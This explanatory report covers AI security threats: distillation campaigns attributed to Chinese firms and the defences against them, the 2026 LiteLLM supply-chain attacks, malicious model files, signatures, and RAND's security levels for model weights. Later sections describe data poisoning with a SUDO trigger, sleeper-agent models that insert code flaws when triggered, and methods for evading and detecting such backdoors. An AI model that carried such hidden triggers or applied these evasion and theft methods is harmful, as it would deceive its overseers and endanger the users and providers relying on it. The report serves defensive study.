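OpenAI made similar claims in a letter to a House of Representatives committee on 12 February. It said people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions through routers that hid where requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect answers for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appears in The News. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes another passage, in which OpenAI says Chinese developers have gone beyond collecting reasoning and now combine several methods of producing and cleaning training data. Google's threat researchers also published a report on 12 February that covered distillation, according to the references in Mahmood's written testimony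 to Congress.

ASIS International reports that the White House backed the accusation in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, which named China among the foreign actors running distillation campaigns. The NSA, CISA and FBI followed on 8 September with a more detailed advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says they took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

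The advisory covers more companies and models than Anthropic could observe by itself, but some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it can't have contributed to R1 as first released. This is a reason not to treat every entry in the lists as established, though it doesn't disprove the main accusation.

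China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Moonshot declined to comment.

### Why each query looks legitimate

Anthropic gives an example of a prompt similar to those in the campaigns, with instructions for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. A bank or a student could send the same text. Anthropic noticed such prompts only because variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

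Some of the queries may have come from real customers. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded requests meant for its own Kimi models to Claude, showed customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek did much the same. No filter could identify such a request as distillation from its wording, because the person who wrote it simply wanted an answer.

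Limits on each account's use don't help much either. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. If the accounts shared the work equally, each sent fewer than six requests a day. The support company's assistant handles 2,000 emails a day and makes at least two requests to the model for each, so it sends at least 4,000 a day from a single account. A daily limit low enough to stop Moonshot's accounts would therefore also stop the assistant after at most two emails.

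Alibaba's campaign was less thinly spread, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges in a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A limit of 100 exchanges per account per day would have raised Alibaba's costs by forcing it to find over eight times as many accounts to keep up that volume. But honest businesses would also need permission to exceed the limit.

### Linking accounts and checking identities

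A provider can look for accounts that pretend to be unrelated but behave as one customer. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs from CISA's advisory, including round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and coordinated behaviour across accounts. The support assistant also runs through the night and sends the same system prompt with every email, so the better clue is hundreds of supposedly separate customers sharing a payment card or a prompt template.

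A provider can ban the accounts together once it has linked them. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation for this reason. But when it banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic soon moved to another group of accounts. Resellers also mix distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. In February, Anthropic described one such network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

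Campaigns also spread across several providers and cloud services, so the advisory recommends sharing information between them. Sharing lets each company see more of a campaign, but more companies then hold records of who asked what. A provider that promises zero data retention has no stored prompts to compare afterwards, so it has to detect the pattern as requests arrive or rely on payment and network records.

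Identity checks make new accounts harder to open. Anthropic now asks some users for proof of identity when it detects signs of resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, and bans those who fail. It has also tightened checks on education, research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters often used. Stolen API keys get around these checks because the account belongs to a real customer. A front company can also get around them. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a shell company that sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the conversations.

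Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, describes a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use. A large company can send documents and wait for approval, but a student or small start-up may give up or lack documents the provider accepts.

None of these checks stops a developer who buys saved conversations instead of querying the model. Anthropic says SenseTime did this. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that such purchases are hard to stop because the original conversations came from legitimate accounts. In Dragos's tests, resellers read their customers' logs, which shows that an intermediary could easily collect these conversations.

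### Hiding or altering the reasoning

Providers now mostly show customers a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the full trace. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026) reported that customers could recover hidden reasoning that commercial services had encrypted. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot had done this with Claude. Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from altering the earlier parts of a conversation that Claude's reasoning depends on, and is working on further protection.

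Providers can fix a flaw of that kind, but *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* suggests that distillation can still work when the reasoning stays hidden. The researchers trained a model to write plausible reasoning from the question, the answer and, where available, the summary. Student models trained on this reconstructed reasoning improved substantially, even when the teacher was stronger than both the student and the model that did the reconstruction. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective but does not prevent it, because the customer still needs to receive an answer.

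An honest customer checking a model's advice on a contract also can't follow the steps that led to it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that summaries can introduce errors and leave out important steps.

That paper tests a different defence, which alters the most important sentences in a visible trace. Students trained on the altered traces learned less, and the text remained coherent. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that defences against distillation fail easily after reinforcement learning. This is a serious weakness because a developer that can afford to distil a leading model at scale can usually afford reinforcement learning as well.

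The US advisory recommends subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. Help Net Security adds that providers can shorten the reasoning or send suspects to a weaker model without telling them. If a provider's detector wrongly flagged 1% of a million honest accounts, 10,000 paying customers would get worse answers. The support company, if it were among them, might never learn why its replies had become less accurate. Distillers might detect the change, since the advisory says they already run quality checks for such countermeasures.

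### Watermarks

A watermark could help a provider prove that someone had trained on its answers. One method uses a secret key to mark half of the possible tokens as favoured at each step and makes the model choose them slightly more often. Ordinary text contains about 500 favoured tokens in every 1,000, and rarely more than 530 or fewer than 470. If the model's answers contain 600, anyone with the key can recognise them as the model's.

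A student trained on those answers may also choose the favoured tokens slightly more often. If it chose them 51% of the time, 1,000 tokens would be too few to detect the difference. In 100,000 tokens, the excess would be about 1,000, more than six times the typical chance variation, and the provider could collect that much text by querying the student. However, a developer can weaken the watermark by rewording the answers or mixing them with other data. The provider would also have to rule out innocent sources, because customers post watermarked answers on public websites and any developer may collect those pages.

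### Keeping the strongest models off general sale

Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Limiting access to approved organisations makes it much harder to spread queries over thousands of new accounts, though it also keeps out nearly all legitimate customers.

Safeguards on one model may lead people to copy another instead. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil the hacking skills of the publicly available model Fable but gave up because of its stricter safeguards. Zhipu's staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, which they considered less well protected.

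### Is it theft?

Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in Global Times, that China's commerce ministry responded to the US accusations by calling distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US. The ministry says the accusations have no legal basis and threatens countermeasures if the US acts on them.

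Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate, but objects to large, covert campaigns without permission, especially those that use false identities and stolen cards. Paying with a stolen card is fraud regardless of how the buyer uses the answers, while a developer that paid honestly and trained on the answers might only have broken a contract. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) reports that the terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict automated extraction of answers or the use of answers to train competing models. A developer that bought conversations from a reseller may never have accepted those terms.

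Fortune (2026) describes the dispute as one over the line between theft and standard industry practice. Computer Weekly points out that US developers are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. Moonshot publishes that model's weights, so nobody needs a fake account to use it. The complaint about fraud therefore doesn't apply to this example, but the example does support the ministry's claim that learning from another company's model is common.

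US lawmakers haven't settled the question. A bipartisan bill proposed in October would have NIST help companies defend themselves against distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Some had expected the government to put the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign firms, but it had not done so by mid-October (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). A month later, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to list them and Congress to pass a separate bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

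## How can an operator tell that a model or its software has been altered?

An attacker who alters a model, or the software that runs it, can harm every organisation that installs the altered version. Most will do so as part of a normal update.

### What the support assistant is built from

The support company wrote only a small part of the software that handles a customer's email. Outside developers wrote its gateway, which relies on many libraries (packages of ready-made code) by other people. The inference provider's serving software also relies on libraries, and it loads the model from files that another company may have produced. That company probably trained the model largely on text from strangers' websites.

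In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software before it reaches the user. Python programmers usually get libraries from PyPI, a public index, using an installer called pip. It downloads the package they name and everything that package needs. Many companies instead download a Docker image, which bundles a program with its libraries. Either way, the company's own machine requests the software and runs it with whatever access the program has.

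The open-source gateway LiteLLM suffered two such attacks in 2026. Like other gateways, it often holds keys to several AI providers, and Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments.

### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026), who work at LiteLLM, trace the October attack to 27 May, when someone mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to a system the project used for running AI agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the file and recognised that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key.

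On 10 October, an attacker used that key to enter the system. The system's agents proposed code changes on GitHub using a token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token's scope was not restricted, so the attacker gained control of all the project's repositories (stores of code) on GitHub. GitHub had issued the token after the owner passed a second login check, and did not repeat that check before sensitive changes.

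The attacker then added automated jobs to internal repositories. The jobs ran on the project's build system and sent out the secrets available there, including tokens for two more engineers. The attacker also got into other internal systems and looked mainly for keys to AI providers.

LiteLLM normally required an account tied to one device in its office to approve each release. That week it had relaxed the rule to release fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker tried to make the release system fetch its code from a different repository, but could not get the change approved. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change. They used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it.

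Keeping the office device in the process might not have stopped this. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with an owner's token could also have removed the requirement to use it, though that would have left more obvious traces in the logs.

The rest happened within hours. The times below come from Jensen and Wang, Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) and Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026).

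| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0, with malware in it, appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Docker images with the same malware appear |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's team learns of the release |
| 13:23 | The PyPI package becomes unavailable |
| 14:20 | The team finishes removing the Docker images |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is testing stolen Amazon credentials |

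TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* reports that several security companies spotted the package within six minutes, but it stayed on PyPI for another hour and a half.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the bad package, according to Martin. The number of victims is different, because one organisation can download a package many times and security scanners download packages too. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. LiteLLM usually gets about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 237,000 in the time the bad package was available. If traffic was normal that morning, about four in five downloads were of other versions.

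The malware collected cloud logins, saved browser passwords and the provider keys in LiteLLM's database. It ran whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM, so an engineer who ran pip to check for the bad version would have set it off again. The attacker tested which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials gave access to, as in LLMjacking.

### The March compromise and Mercor

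The earlier attack began with Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) explains that after an initial breach, Aqua replaced its credentials over several days. The intruder could have used a credential that still worked to read the new ones. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy.

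LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the scanner in an environment that also contained the project's PyPI publishing tokens. TeamPCP took the tokens and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. The versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *security townhall updates*. The researcher who raised the alarm noticed the malware because it badly disrupted his own computer.

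Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock later obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Another company, CloudSEK, reached a similar total but warned that the figure showed exposure, not confirmed breaches.

Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers, confirmed a breach and told TechCrunch that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise. The stolen material could be valuable to competitors, because training data can reveal what a developer is teaching its next model. Wired reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor.

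### Why a firewall admits a trusted update

When the support company updates its gateway, its server opens a connection to PyPI. The network firewall allows this because the company needs updates. TLS confirms that the server is PyPI and that nobody altered the file in transit. Both checks would have passed on 21 October, since PyPI was distributing exactly the file that LiteLLM's release system had sent it. A virus scanner compares files with known malware, so it may miss a new malicious release.

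The firewall had a better chance of catching the malware when it sent out the stolen data. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* reports that the malware encrypted the data and sent it to a domain that combined LiteLLM's name with the ending ".dev". The encryption would have hidden any passwords from a firewall scanning outgoing traffic, and an employee reading the logs might have thought the domain belonged to the project.

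A short list of permitted destinations would have blocked that transfer, because the support company's gateway needs to reach only its inference provider and a few internal machines. Such a list is harder to keep for a developer's laptop, which connects to hundreds of sites. The malware also checked a file on GitHub every hour for the address of a server that would supply more code. Many companies permit GitHub, so they would have had to block the server listed in the file to stop the download.

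### Making a bad update less dangerous

LiteLLM could have blocked the route used in the October attack by revoking one key at any time in the 136 days between the key's exposure and its use. Deleting a published secret is not enough, because someone may already have copied it. The agents' GitHub token could also have been limited to proposing changes in particular repositories, so that the attacker would have needed another way to take control of the releases.

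LiteLLM's users could not revoke the project's keys, but they could control when they installed its updates. A company can pin a version by telling the installer to use exactly 1.106.2, for example, instead of the newest release. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says that users of its official Docker image escaped the March attack because that image used pinned libraries. In October, the Docker label "latest" pointed to a malicious image, so a company that wanted a fixed version had to specify the image's hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents.

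Pinning also preserves old flaws. A company that never updated would remain open to the LiteLLM flaw that gave intruders administrator credentials. It has to update eventually, but it can wait a few days after each release before installing it. A one-day delay would have avoided all three malicious releases, two in March and one in October. The security company GMO Flatt says its service holds new PyPI packages for three days and that none of its users suffered harm in October.

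Delaying the installation of new package versions works only if someone else examines them first, and malware that stays inactive for a month could outlast the delay. The delay also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, so a company needs a way to approve urgent security fixes early.

Isolation limits what a malicious package can steal. LiteLLM's build system ran the scanner in the same environment as its publishing tokens. If a separate job had held the tokens and never run third-party tools, the malicious scanner could not have read them. The support company can test updates on a machine that holds no live keys. But isolating the build system would not have been enough in October, because the attacker had owner permissions and could change how the system worked.

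Anyone who ran the malicious release has to replace every credential the machine could reach, because removing the package does not recover data it has already sent out. On 21 October, the attacker was testing stolen credentials less than three hours after the package was removed from PyPI.

### Model files that run code

A model file should contain little more than numbers, but some formats can also contain code that runs when the file is loaded. Python's pickle format stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. An instruction can call a function named in the file, including one that runs commands on the computer. A malicious pickle file can therefore take over a machine while it is loading, before the model has answered any prompts. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, has long saved weights in this format.

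The safetensors format avoids this. The file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each table of weights. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function.

Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has limited what a pickle file may call by default. Earlier versions offered the same protection as an option, but researchers found a way for a file to run code even with the option on. Scanners that search pickle files for dangerous instructions can also fail. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had missed. The files were deliberately broken, but their malicious instructions ran before the loader reached the error.

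A downloaded model can run malicious code even if its weights are in a safe format. Some models on Hugging Face come with Python programs that run if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The GGUF format, which llama.cpp uses, can include a template for arranging a conversation into a prompt. In 2024, a flaw in a related Python library let a malicious template run commands. An operator should therefore load an unfamiliar model, whatever its format, on a machine without live keys or outside connections.

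None of these precautions shows whether someone has changed a model's weights. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. On a standard test, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in the real developer's name, EleutherAI.

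### Comparing hashes

A cryptographic hash can detect changes to a model or its software. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins `2cf24dba`, and that of "Hello" begins `185f8db3`. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. An operator can therefore calculate the hash of a downloaded model and compare it with the one the developer published. If the hashes match, the files are the same.

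The published hash has to come from somewhere the attacker does not control, because someone who can replace a model on a website can often replace the hash beside it too. A hash that the operator saved earlier is safer, but it can only confirm that a file matches one the operator already had, so it can't show whether a new version is genuine.

### What a valid signature proves

A digital signature helps an operator check new versions of a model. The developer keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. To sign a model, the developer's software calculates a hash for each file, lists the hashes and signs the list with the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key. Because the list includes every file, the signature covers the model's settings and templates as well as its weights. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released software for signing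 models in this way.

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since someone with access to the private key signed them. The operator also has to check who signed them, because "EleuterAI" could have signed its edited model with its own key and the signature would have been valid.

A signature also does not show that the files were sound when they were signed. After the March attack, LiteLLM promised records that would let users "independently verify that a release came from us". LiteLLM later acknowledged that in October its own system had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Checking the signature would have falsely reassured users, because the release did come from LiteLLM's system.

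The build records contained a better clue, because they listed the source of the code as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm". A person could easily miss the hyphen, but a program that required the exact name would have rejected the release. Comparing the package with the public source code would also have helped, because the three malicious files existed only in the package. An attacker with an owner's token could have avoided both checks by putting the malware in the real repository, though someone reading the code there might have noticed it.

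Since November, LiteLLM's release system has used keyless signing instead of a stored key. A signing service issues a certificate that lasts for minutes and names the system that requested it, so there is no long-lived key to steal and use elsewhere. But the October attacker used LiteLLM's real release system, which would still have received a valid certificate. Attestation of running software has the same limit.

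### A hidden trigger from 250 documents

The developer may also unknowingly sign a harmful model. In data poisoning, an attacker plants text where a developer is likely to collect training data, such as on a public web page. The text can teach the model to respond abnormally to a specific phrase, called a trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Later hash and signature checks will pass because the model already had this behaviour when training finished.

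In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned text this takes. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more training text, as is usual. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text.

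Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred tokens chosen at random. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. To test this, they gave each model ordinary passages with and without the trigger and measured how improbable its continuations were as normal text.

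With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably. With 250, it worked on all four model sizes, although the largest model had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Success in this experiment depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models much harder to poison.

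The study tested a deliberately simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to notice and does little harm by itself. It does not show that 250 documents could make a model leak customer records or write subtly insecure code. The largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers say they do not know whether the pattern holds for larger models. They also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

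Even gibberish could be a nuisance to the support company, because anyone can send its assistant an email containing the trigger. If the assistant puts several emails into one prompt, one containing the trigger could spoil the replies to other customers.

### How well can anyone find a hidden trigger?

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a trigger, because the tester would have to include the right phrase by chance. Further training may not remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

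Someone who has the weights can look inside the model. Anthropic's follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, reported that a simple classifier could detect when a model with a hidden trigger was about to misbehave by reading the model's internal numbers. The classifier ranked a triggered prompt above a normal one more than 99% of the time. But the researchers had planted these triggers themselves, and they cautioned that triggers that arise in other ways may be harder to detect.

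*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers designed to find triggers they did not know in advance. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training text, then tests which fragments change its internal behaviour in the way a trigger does. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A trigger that makes a model write slightly worse code in many different ways is harder to find.

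Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a model can hide a trigger that no practical amount of querying will reveal, if standard cryptography is secure. Their trigger is a digital signature, so finding one would mean forging a signature. Hiding such a trigger requires control over the training, which someone who only plants web pages does not have.

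The support company can't use the Microsoft scanner on its provider's model because it doesn't have the weights. It can ask the provider where the training data came from and whether anyone has scanned the model, but it has to rely on the answers. Restrictions outside the model still work even if the model has a hidden trigger. If software opens only the sender's own orders, a triggered model can spoil the reply but can't look up anyone else's address.

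## What would it take to prevent the theft of model weights?

An intruder on the provider's machines might copy the model's weights, which the support company never sees. The thief would then have the model itself rather than the imitation that distillation produces.

### Why weights are hard to guard

A provider can't keep a model's weights only in offline storage and still sell its answers, because the model can't run unless the weights are in a machine's memory. A busy provider keeps copies on many machines, which handle customers' requests all day. Its researchers also need the model to test it and train it further, and some customers run a model on their own premises.

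According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, a thief who has a model's weights also needs its architecture and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is the plan of how the model's layers fit together, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. By comparison, training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

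A company can't revoke stolen model weights the way it can cancel a stolen API key. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that thieves could also remove the safeguards a developer has trained into a model and distribute the altered version widely. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024.

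The defender has two advantages. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so they are slow to move, and very few jobs require anyone to read all of them.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They identified 38 routes to the weights, and attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes against real systems. The routes fall into nine categories:

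- running unauthorised code
- misusing credentials
- breaking the access-control system
- going around that system
- attacks specific to AI
- reaching isolated networks or picking up leaked signals
- physical entry
- tampering with suppliers
- recruiting or coercing people

The break-in at the password manager LastPass followed an ordinary route. The intruder first exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix had come out. RAND advises companies to update software often and to store weights only on servers, so that a compromised laptop contains no copy. An intruder might still steal a login from the laptop, so RAND also recommends hardware security keys.

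Attackers can also use objects that people plug in, such as a $180 USB cable that can give them full remote control of a device. Defences include regular searches of the premises for unauthorised devices and, for stronger protection, a ban on devices near the machines that store the weights. Searching rooms and updating old media software address different attacks, so RAND warns that extra spending on one category doesn't make up for a gap in another.

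RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines a security level to match each class. Every level includes all the controls of the levels before it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, least privilege, access logs | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews | None specified |
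| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, interfaces that resist copying | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing | Four |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storing weights | Eight |

The experts also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route. According to RAND, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance. These estimates cover a single step of an attack on an average technology company with SL1 security, so they are not estimates of the chance of stealing weights from a well-defended laboratory.

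The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and disagreed much more about states. RAND thinks its estimates may be too low, because most of the attacks security officials described to its researchers had never become public.

### Fewer copies and less direct access

In 2024, RAND listed several measures that laboratories should adopt first. Few laboratories had them at the time, though RAND thought all were feasible within a year. The first is to keep every copy of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. A provider that serves customers around the world needs many running copies, but it doesn't need old copies left on test servers. RAND considers this measure a prerequisite for many other controls, since a company can't monitor a copy it doesn't know about.

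The next measure is to reduce the number of people who can access the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless this number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

A hardened interface makes this dispute less important because it lets people use a model without being able to copy it. For example, a researcher testing how well a model sorts refund emails might send test emails through a small program and get back the answers and a score. The program has no command for reading the weights file, so neither she nor an intruder using her account can simply download it. RAND recommends keeping the program's code short and using as little outside software as possible, which leaves fewer flaws to find.

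The interface also has to limit the numbers it returns. Carlini and colleagues calculated the last layer of commercial models from scores alone, and a researcher studying a model's inner workings may ask for far more detailed numbers. Each new research function therefore needs its own check for what it could reveal.

### Approval by two people

An employee with access to the weights might accept a bribe or give in to blackmail. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, a company should require more than one person to approve sensitive operations, such as copying the weights to a new machine.

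Cryptography can enforce this rule by splitting a key. Suppose the weights are encrypted and the key is the number 58. One custodian holds the random number 73, and another holds 85. Adding the two gives 158, and dropping the hundreds digit gives the key. The first custodian learns nothing about the key from 73 alone, because the key could still be any number from 0 to 99, depending on the other share. Real keys are far longer, but splitting them works the same way.

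An intruder with two stolen identities can get past a rule that requires two people's approval. In October's attack on LiteLLM, the intruder started the malicious release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Requiring each custodian to use a hardware key in person would make that harder, but two custodians can still conspire. A busy custodian may also approve whatever a trusted colleague asks for, just as users of AI agents may approve every prompt.

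RAND therefore pairs this rule with an insider-threat programme, in which staff and software monitor the weights for unusual access. Employees should know about this monitoring, which may deter some of them from theft. At SL4, the company also occasionally tests employees' integrity and vets investors and others with influence over it.

### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a network, which slows the theft of weights because the files are large. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours to leave. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, it takes about 93 days. The lower speed gives the company three months to notice a theft, so the limit is useful even if it can't detect the theft itself.

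A limit on the rate of outgoing data is practical only if the provider's normal output is small, as text usually is. At 50 tokens a second and roughly 4 bytes per token, one answer uses 1,600 bits a second. A limit of 1 megabit per second leaves room for about 625 answers at once, not counting the extra data that network protocols add. A service that writes 100,000 answers at once needs 160 megabits per second. A thief who took over that entire connection could move a terabyte in under 14 hours, though customers would notice that they were getting no answers. Moving the same amount with only 1% of the connection would take about 58 days.

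RAND's experts disagreed sharply over these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to reconcile with legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. The figures above suggest that both groups can be right about different systems. A tight limit suits a research cluster that sends out a few results a day much better than a popular chatbot, and a text model better than a video model.

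Limiting network traffic also does not stop someone from stealing a disk. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the company still needs locked rooms, searches and encrypted disks whose keys it stores elsewhere.

Thieves can also compress the weights before sending them out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) estimates that this can cut the time a theft takes by multiple orders of magnitude. At 1 megabit per second, sending out a copy would take about nine days if it were compressed to 0.1 terabytes, and 22 hours at 0.01 terabytes. A heavily compressed model may perform worse, but a thief might accept that. The paper also considers thieves who hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to many user accounts. An alarm triggered only by unusual traffic volumes could miss this.

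The limit on outbound data has to apply to all connections combined, because ten connections at 1 megabit per second each would let the terabyte out in nine days. It also has to stay in place after a break-in, because intruders in LLMjacking cases changed cloud firewall rules once they had enough permissions. RAND therefore asks for limits built into hardware at SL4, so that an intruder with an administrator's password can't remove them.

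### What laboratories have in place

Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary egress limits with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual network use suggests that someone is taking weights. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to finish taking the weights before being detected. It also found that, to set limits, it had to learn what data was leaving its systems and why.

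The limits were among more than 100 controls. Others required two people to authorise access to weights and allowed only approved programs to run on employees' computers. Anthropic designed these controls mainly to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. It said in the same announcement that it still needed to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

A Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 suggests that the leading laboratories are still not secure enough to withstand attacks by states. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, two people familiar with security assessments said that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, though Reuters could not verify this. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3.

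RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme, so these ratings depend on the raters' judgement. In their replies, as summarised in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the companies did not claim a higher level. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment and that protecting the most powerful models required cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

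### A standard for the strongest attackers

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe what protection against the most capable states might require. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI laboratories and data-centre companies. They assume attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion and know techniques that the public won't discover for years.

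The draft has 43 controls in ten families, including access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk. Each control adds instructions to an existing one in NIST's general security catalogue. The list is only a first instalment, because the task force limited it to measures that take years to prepare. It wants laboratories to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding they need to.

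Under the draft, a laboratory would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights would stay in smaller "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building. Training and inference would run there, using only code that had passed tests and carried a valid signature. Hardware would cap the data leaving each enclave. The draft gives no figure for the cap, which has to depend on the model's size.

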